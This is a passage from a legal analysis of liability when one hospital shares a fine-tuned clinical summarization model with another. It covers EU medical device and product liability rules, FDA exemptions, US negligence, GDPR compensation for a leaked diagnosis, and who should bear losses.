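For listed uses, a system already on the market before December 2, 2027 comes under the rules only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. If B installed a triage model in early 2027, fine-tuning it in 2028 could therefore bring it under the rules. A public hospital that counts as a public authority may have to comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies the system.

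### Devices that European hospitals make for themselves

Software is a medical device under EU law if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or predicting disease. A tool that only shortens notes may not qualify, but one that picks out the facts a doctor needs to prescribe safely might. A's description of the model's intended use could determine whether it qualifies.

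A manufacturer must normally complete a conformity assessment and put a CE mark on a medical device before selling it. Article 5(5) of the Medical Devices Regulation exempts devices that an EU hospital makes and uses only internally, as long as it doesn't make them on an industrial scale. The hospital must still meet the basic safety requirements, use a quality management system, document the device and review how it performs. It must also show that no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs equally well.

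The exemption also bars the hospital from transferring the device to another legal entity, which is a direct obstacle for A. Two sites of the same legal entity can share a model, but A and B are separate institutions. Sending B a copy probably counts as a transfer even though A keeps its own, because otherwise the condition would hardly ever apply to software.

A has a better argument if it sends the weights as research material rather than as a finished tool. B would then use them to make its own device and rely on its own exemption. B's fine-tuning supports this view, and A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision* describes in-house devices as ones that a health institution has "manufactured or modified". But the boundary between research material and a device is unclear, and if A's model card presents the model as ready to draft summaries for doctors,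 a regulator could decide that A had already made and transferred a device. B would also need A's training records to document how its device was made.

The exemption doesn't help A if it sells a CE-marked model. A's assessment covers only the version A sold. If B fine-tunes the model in a way that could affect its compliance, B may take on the duties of a manufacturer, unless it can treat its version as an in-house device.

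A pending European Commission proposal from December 2025 would let a hospital transfer an in-house device to another health institution if this is justified in the interest of public health, patient safety or patients' health, or to deal with a public health emergency. Both institutions would have to keep the device traceable, and the recipient would have to report any incident to the sender. If an equivalent commercial device appeared later, the hospital could keep making and using its own for up to 10 years.

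The proposal adds no matching duty for A to warn B about defects, though A's existing duty to take corrective action might cover this. It also doesn't explain what happens when the recipient changes the device. If B's fine-tuned model omits an allergy, the cause could be A's training or B's. B should still report the incident to A, because A's doctors and other recipients may be using a model with the same fault.

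The reform is not yet law. National governments had not agreed on a joint position by June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). The European Parliament's health committee voted on December 3 to keep most of the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027. The UK Government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected adoption date. Until the new rules apply, A and B have to follow the ban on transfers.

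The same proposal would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly. Several governments support this because it would give manufacturers one set of rules. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies that earn money from such assessments, warns that exempting devices from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its concern is relevant to B, which may lose the right under Article 25 to get information from A if the change passes. B would then depend even more on its contract.

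### Software that US hospitals build and share

US law has no close equivalent of the European exemption for hospitals. It does exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice. In its 2022 guidance on device software, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that a doctor who writes a medical app doesn't become a manufacturer by using it with patients or by letting colleagues in a group practice use it. But a doctor who distributes the app, with labeling or promotion that shows it is intended for use by other doctors, generally does become one.

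If the model is a medical device and A posted it online and advertised it to hospitals, A would probably be a manufacturer. A's status is less clear if it sent the model privately to B, because the FDA's example doesn't cover sharing with one separate institution. The guidance also doesn't explain how far an exemption for practitioners protects a large hospital whose engineers build the software. B could argue that it fine-tuned the model only for its own doctors' use, but this wouldn't settle whether A was allowed to send it.

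The summarizer may not count as a medical device. Congress has excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions, as long as it doesn't analyze medical images and lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. A doctor can compare a summary with the notes, so A can reasonably argue that its model qualifies. That argument would be weaker if B used the model where doctors had no time to check, and a model that analyzes X-rays can't qualify.

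If the FDA had cleared A's model as a device, the clearance would cover A's version and not B's modified version. Manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance, but the plan covers only the changes it describes, so B couldn't assume that it allowed fine-tuning on B's notes. B can ask the FDA for free written feedback before using the model.

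## Who is liable to a person who is harmed

Hospital B's patient never agreed to the contract between the hospitals, so the contract can't stop her from suing either of them. Whether she wins depends on liability law, which differs between countries and is about to change in the EU. The patient at Hospital A whose diagnosis appeared in an output has different claims, mostly under data protection law.

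### Fault and defect

Most injury claims are for negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result. A hospital that took every reasonable precaution isn't negligent, even if the claimant was injured.

Liability for a defective product is often called strict liability because the claimant doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. She does have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. In practice strict liability overlaps with negligence, especially in the US, where courts often ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design.

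Manufacturers were once protected from most claims by injured people with whom they had no contract. That began to change with *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), in which a driver sued Buick after a wheel on his car collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company. New York's highest court still held Buick liable, because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. B is in a similar position because it put somebody else's component into use, but 8 billion weights are much harder to inspect than a wheel.

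### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from December 9, 2026, and a 1985 law covers older products. If B started using its model in November 2026, the 1985 law would apply until somebody substantially modified it.

People, but not organizations, can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of private data. Neither a contract nor a national ceiling can limit what the patient recovers. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was responsible. Her right normally ends 10 years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Both hospitals should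 therefore keep old versions of the model and their test records for at least 10 years.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now counts software as a product, whether customers download it or use it online. Its recitals, or explanatory notes, give AI systems as an example but exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book or "the mere source code of software". In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice had similarly ruled that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

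A would have only a weak argument that weights are also information because they do nothing until B's software runs them. A computer program also does nothing until somebody runs it, and the recitals address damage that software causes when it runs. Even if weights alone aren't a product, they could be a component of one, because the directive's definition of a component includes intangible items. No court has yet decided the point.

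### Who counts as the manufacturer after fine-tuning

B could be a manufacturer even if it never supplies the model to anyone else, because the definition includes organizations that develop a product for their own use. To count, they must put the product into service as part of a commercial activity, but under the recitals this condition can cover products made for a publicly funded service. A public hospital that charges patients nothing may therefore be liable as the manufacturer of its own summarizer.

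B's patient could also claim from A, as the maker of a defective component. Whether she can depends largely on how A supplied the weights:

| How A supplied the weights | Can the patient claim from A? | Can she claim from B as manufacturer? |
|---|---|---|
| For a fee | Yes, if the weights were defective | Yes |
| Free, to promote a paid service | Yes, if the weights were defective | Yes |
| Free to B alone, for research | Probably not, unless a court considers the supply commercial | Yes |
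| As open-source software, outside any commercial activity | No | Yes, including for defects in A's weights |

The open-source exemption covers only software that anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute. Weights under a research-only license wouldn't qualify, although A could still argue that it had never supplied them commercially. Supplying a model for free can still be commercial if A gets something else in return, and supplying software in exchange for personal data usually is.

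Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes the manufacturer of the new version. Product safety law defines what counts as substantial. If that law has no rule for the product, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and must also create a new hazard or increase the risk. If A had assessed the risks of fine-tuning by recipients, B's fine-tuning might not meet this test.

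A could also remain liable for what B did. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by saying that a defect arose later if the defect came from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, and a modification is within A's control if A "authorises or consents to" it. If A is a commercial sender, a license that permits fine-tuning might therefore make A liable for a defect that B's fine-tuning introduced. Courts may decide that general permission isn't enough, but A should still specify which kinds of fine-tuning it authorizes.

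A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part it didn't affect. B might be able to prove this if it trained only an adapter, but it would be much harder after full fine-tuning.

### Proving that a model was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning doesn't make a dangerous product safe, so A can't avoid liability just by writing on the model card that the summarizer sometimes omits allergies. But courts consider how the maker presents a product, and people may reasonably expect less of a draft for a doctor to review than of a finished summary.

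If the patient shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Because A's training notes contain other patients' confidential information, the court might let an expert examine them privately or order A to produce only test results.

The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

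- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. This includes failing to keep operating logs that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle.

If a defect is established and typically causes this kind of harm, the court also presumes that it caused the harm here. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. According to the recitals, machine learning is one example of such complexity, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

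A missed allergy is less clearly a malfunction than an exploding bottle, because people expect language models to make mistakes and a sensitivity of 92% implies that the model will miss some allergies. The patient would have a stronger case if the model missed allergies far more often than A claimed, or if it omitted one that the notes stated plainly.

Manufacturers have a "development risk" defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. This defense might not succeed for B, even if no inspection could find the backdoor. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), which applied the 1985 rules, an English judge rejected the defense for blood infected with hepatitis C. No test at the time could identify the infected bags, but doctors knew that some blood carried the virus. Developers likewise know that some models may contain backdoors. It also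 wouldn't help B that an intruder planted the backdoor, because a third party's act doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the patient.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

EU member states must write the directive into national law by December 9. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Another 12 had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress.

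Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and it takes effect on December 9 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Sweden will probably be late, because the law that a parliamentary committee backed in November would start on January 1, 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). Other countries may have finished their laws since August.

If a country misses the deadline, patients generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private hospital, but judges must still interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. Patients of a public hospital may have a better chance, because EU law sometimes lets people rely on an overdue directive against a public body.

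National laws will also differ in some details. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that Finland's draft has no development risk defense, whereas Germany and most other countries with published laws keep it. Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to create new documents by organizing existing information, but Finland's doesn't. This could matter if A has test results for individual patients but has never calculated how often its model omits allergies.

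The directive doesn't help a patient who sues a hospital that merely used someone else's model carelessly. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier to prove. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a replacement in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the Act mainly regulates how organizations build and use AI, and doesn't give injured people a general right to compensation.

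### Negligence in American hospitals

A US patient would usually sue her doctor and hospital first. She would need expert evidence that a competent doctor would have checked her allergies instead of relying on the summary. Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence, and many states also hold them responsible for their own failures, such as using unsafe equipment. B could therefore be negligent if it installed the model without testing it on its own notes, even if the doctor acted reasonably.

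Nobody yet knows how much testing a court would expect. If most hospitals install models without local tests, B could argue that it followed normal practice, but courts can decide that normal practice is careless. B's testing records would be its best evidence, unless they show that it found the problem and used the model anyway.

The patient could also sue A for careless training, testing or warnings. A might rely on the learned intermediary rule, under which the maker of a prescription drug or medical device usually has to warn the doctor rather than the patient, so that the doctor can weigh the risk for each patient. The rule protects a maker only if its warning was adequate, and it generally doesn't excuse a defective design.

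The rule fits hospital AI poorly. The doctor who reads a summary may never have seen the model card, because a hospital committee chose the model. A would probably argue instead that it could rely on B, as an expert buyer, to pass on the warning. B should therefore show the model's important limits next to the summary, where the doctor will see them.

### Whether a model is a product in the US

In the US, state law usually governs product liability, and courts have traditionally limited it to physical objects that businesses sell. Many courts also treat hospitals as providers of services rather than sellers of the equipment they use, so B would be harder to sue for a defective product there than in the EU. If A gave the model away, it could also argue that it wasn't a seller.

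The closest ruling about a model that one institution passed to another is *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020). New Jersey's courts had adopted a formula that a charitable foundation developed to estimate whether defendants would commit crimes if released before trial. A mother sued after a man released under the system allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the formula wasn't a product under New Jersey law, partly because nobody had distributed it commercially and partly because it consisted of information and recommendations. The ruling isn't binding precedent, but A would cite it.

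By contrast, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide had sued the maker of a chatbot he had used. The judge allowed her product liability claims where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed, as well as claims against Google as an alleged supplier of a component, the underlying language model. That could help a patient who sues the sender of a model. But the ruling was preliminary, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court could review it.

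Two bills introduced in the Senate in 2025 would change developers' liability, one by expanding it and the other by limiting it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September, would treat AI systems as products and could make a user who substantially modifies a system liable as a developer. B's patient would find it easier to sue A under this bill. The RISE Act, which Senator Lummis introduced in June, would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish model cards and technical specifications. The patient might then have to rely on her claim against B and its doctors.

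Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the injury, or argue that somebody else was at fault.

Court decisions offer little guidance on hospital software of any kind. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) found only 51 relevant US decisions about physical injuries involving software, and many concerned conventional programs. There appears to be no published decision, in the US or Europe, on a patient's injury from weights that one hospital sent to another, so any prediction about A and B has to rely on analogy.

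### The United Kingdom

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective goods, but it is unclear whether the Act covers downloaded software. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, began a review of the Act in 2025 that covers digital products and AI. For now, an English patient would be safer suing for negligence. Her doctor could defend himself by showing that a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, provided their view stands up to logical scrutiny.

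Northern Ireland has to adopt the EU directive by December 9 despite being outside the EU, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out. A patient in Belfast could therefore have a strict liability claim that a patient in Manchester lacks, even if the same model injured both.

### Compensation for a leaked diagnosis

A's patient can't claim under the new directive merely because the model revealed her diagnosis. Its recitals leave privacy violations to other laws, chiefly the GDPR. If the disclosure caused her a medically recognized psychological illness, she might try to claim for the illness, but she would still have to prove that a defect caused it.

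Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for both financial and emotional harm. The claimant must prove that somebody broke the GDPR, that she suffered harm, and that the violation caused it. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the harm doesn't have to be serious, but that a violation alone isn't enough. In later cases it accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can qualify as harm, but not a purely hypothetical risk.

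Awards can be small. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that €100 might be appropriate for a Facebook user whose only harm was losing control of personal data. Even at €100 each, A would owe €4 million if all 40,000 patients in its training data proved harm. A patient whose HIV status became known would have a much stronger case than the Facebook user.

If several organizations are responsible for harm from the same processing, each is liable to the patient for the full amount. The one that pays can recover the others' shares from them. Suppose a court awards her €8,000 and finds A 75% responsible. She could collect the full €8,000 from B, which could recover €6,000 from A. If A had no money left, B would bear the whole loss.

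A and B might dispute whether they were involved in the same processing, because A trained the original model and B produced the output. If a court treats these as separate activities, the patient may have to show how each contributed to her harm. An organization can escape liability only by proving that it was "not in any way responsible". B's record of its questions about A's training would help B prove this, unless B had ignored signs of a leak.

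American patients have fewer options. They can't sue under HIPAA, so they must use state laws on confidentiality, negligence or privacy. Federal courts also require proof of concrete harm. In *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023), a patient sued over de-identified records that the University of Chicago had given Google to develop predictive models. An appeals court dismissed the case because he hadn't shown that anyone had identified him or was likely to. A woman who found her name and diagnosis in a model's output could more easily show harm.

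In the UK, the Court of Appeal ruled in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025) that data protection claims don't require harm above a minimum level of seriousness. But claimants who fear misuse of their data must have good reason for that fear.

### The patient with the missed allergy

B's patient should start by getting her medical record, which shows whether her allergy was in the notes and which drug the doctor prescribed. She also needs the summary the doctor saw, and the model version and settings that produced it. If B overwrote that version during an update, the mistake may be impossible to reproduce.

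An expert could then run her notes repeatedly through both the model A sent and B's fine-tuned version, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. If A's version omitted the allergy in 20 of 100 runs and B's omitted it in 80, this would suggest that the problem already existed when A sent the model and that B's fine-tuning made it much worse. A court wouldn't have to follow these percentages, but they would give the hospitals a reasonable starting point for dividing the loss.

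The patient must also prove that the allergy's omission from the summary led to her injury. If the doctor had read the full notes and knew about the allergy, the omission made no difference. If the doctor relied on the summary, the patient could claim that the doctor was negligent, the model was defective, or both. Under the EU directive, the doctor's mistake wouldn't reduce what B owes the patient as manufacturer.

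In the EU, the patient's simplest claim is probably against hospital B, which treated her and put the modified model into service. If hospital A supplied the weights commercially and they were defective, she could recover full compensation from either hospital. National law would then determine how much the hospital that paid could recover from the other, though an indemnity between them could change that amount.

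B would be worse off if A had released the model as noncommercial open-source software, because B would be liable for defects in A's weights but could not recover anything from A under the directive. B could still recover from A if A had been negligent or had given an indemnity, but a model that B simply downloaded would come with no indemnity.

In the US, the patient would probably sue her doctor and B for negligence, and add A if an expert found a fault in its training or warnings. Some states let her collect all her damages from any liable defendant. Others limit each defendant to its own share, so if A were 40% responsible but unable to pay, she could lose 40% of her compensation.

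### The patient with the leaked diagnosis

A's patient must first show that the output was about her. A diagnosis next to her full name and date of birth would be strong evidence, but a common diagnosis next to a common name could be a coincidence. She should keep the output, the prompt and the date, and ask both hospitals what data they hold about her. In Europe she can also ask A who received her data.

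She then needs to know whether the model memorized the diagnosis or inferred it. Only A has the training notes needed to test this, so a court may have to order A to produce the evidence.

If the model memorized her notes, she could argue that A had no legal basis for training on them, failed to secure them, or disclosed them to B unlawfully. Her case against A would be particularly strong if A had told B that it removed every name when hers was still there. She could also claim against B for generating and displaying her data, especially if B let employees use the model after seeing other leaks.

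If the model only inferred the diagnosis, A may not have disclosed her record through the weights. Even then, B could have violated the GDPR by linking a sensitive diagnosis to a named person without a legal basis, even if the diagnosis was wrong.

She must also prove her own harm. If only one doctor at B saw the output, it might cause her little harm, but if it reached her employer, she could lose a job. If both hospitals broke the rules, their shares of the liability should depend on what each contributed to the harm. A controlled the training, and B controlled who could query the model and what happened to its answers.

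### Making the cheapest avoider pay

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. His argument seems to imply that A should pay for harm from training defects, because A knows how it trained the model, and that B should pay for harm from unsuitable use, because B knows its patients and doctors.

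Which institution can prevent the harm at the lowest cost can change with the number of recipients. In the earlier example, B's expected loss from a patient's claim was $11,500 a year. Suppose B can prevent 80% of that loss by displaying its coded allergy list beside each summary, for $3,000 a year. This saves $9,200 a year, so it is worth doing. Suppose A can halve the risk by retraining the model on more varied notes, for $50,000 a year. With one recipient, this saves only $5,750 a year, which is less than it costs.

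If 20 hospitals use A's model and none displays an allergy list, A's improvement saves $115,000 a year and is well worth its cost. If all 20 display the list, the total expected loss falls to $46,000, and A's improvement saves only $23,000. A court that looked only at B's patient could therefore misjudge which precaution makes sense for everyone who uses the model.

The argument also depends on A knowing how its model was trained and B knowing how it uses the model. A knows which notes it trained on, but may know almost nothing about how somebody else trained the base model. B decides how its doctors should use the summaries, but doctors may paste them into referral letters or rely on them in emergencies without telling anybody. Each hospital can find out more, which is a good reason to make it liable for what it could have learned but didn't.

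The argument is harder to apply to a defect that neither hospital could detect. If tests can't find a well-hidden backdoor, making A or B liable won't change that. Liability might still encourage A to choose a base model with better records, or B to limit what its model can do. If no precaution would help at a reasonable cost, the question becomes who can best afford the harm. A hospital can spread the cost through insurance or its budget, while an injured patient usually can't.

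Calabresi suggested that when nobody knows who could avoid the harm most cheaply, the loss should fall on the party best able to bargain with whoever that turns out to be. B is usually a better choice than the patient by this test, because B can negotiate with A before anyone gets hurt. But B can't negotiate with the makers of an open model, who may not know that B downloaded the weights.

### Would strict liability stop hospitals from sharing?

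A public hospital that shares a model for free gets little in return, but could face claims from patients at other hospitals. If 100 hospitals used A's model and each had the same expected loss of $11,500 a year, the total would be $1.15 million a year. Even if A bore only part of this, its lawyers might reasonably advise it not to share the model. Small hospitals and patients with rare diseases would then lose the benefits of models trained elsewhere.

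American lawmakers accepted a similar argument about blood. Almost every state exempted blood suppliers from strict liability, largely out of concern that lawsuits would threaten the supply. After HIV contaminated blood products in the 1980s, these exemptions meant that many infected patients had to prove negligence to win compensation, which left patients to bear much of the loss from a danger they couldn't have detected.

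Strict liability doesn't necessarily stop a public service. English blood services continued to supply blood after losing the hepatitis C case in 2001. But a blood service exists to supply blood, while a hospital can stop sharing models and still treat its patients, so this example doesn't show that A would keep sharing.

The new EU directive largely resolves the objection for noncommercial open-source models by exempting their makers. But a hospital that posts an untested model online may owe injured patients nothing under the directive, while one that charges a modest fee to test, update and support its model can be strictly liable. This difference could discourage hospitals from sharing models that they test and support.

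A public compensation fund or shared insurance could deal with both problems. The directive already allows national schemes to compensate people when nobody is liable or the liable party can't pay. Hospitals that share models could pay into the fund or insurance according to how widely recipients use their models and how well the sharing hospitals test them. A would then still have a financial reason to test carefully, but one claim wouldn't ruin it. Patients' compensation would also depend less on whether A had charged for the model. Hospitals should still have to pay for their own negligence, because otherwise the fund would protect a sender that knew its model omitted allergies and told nobody.
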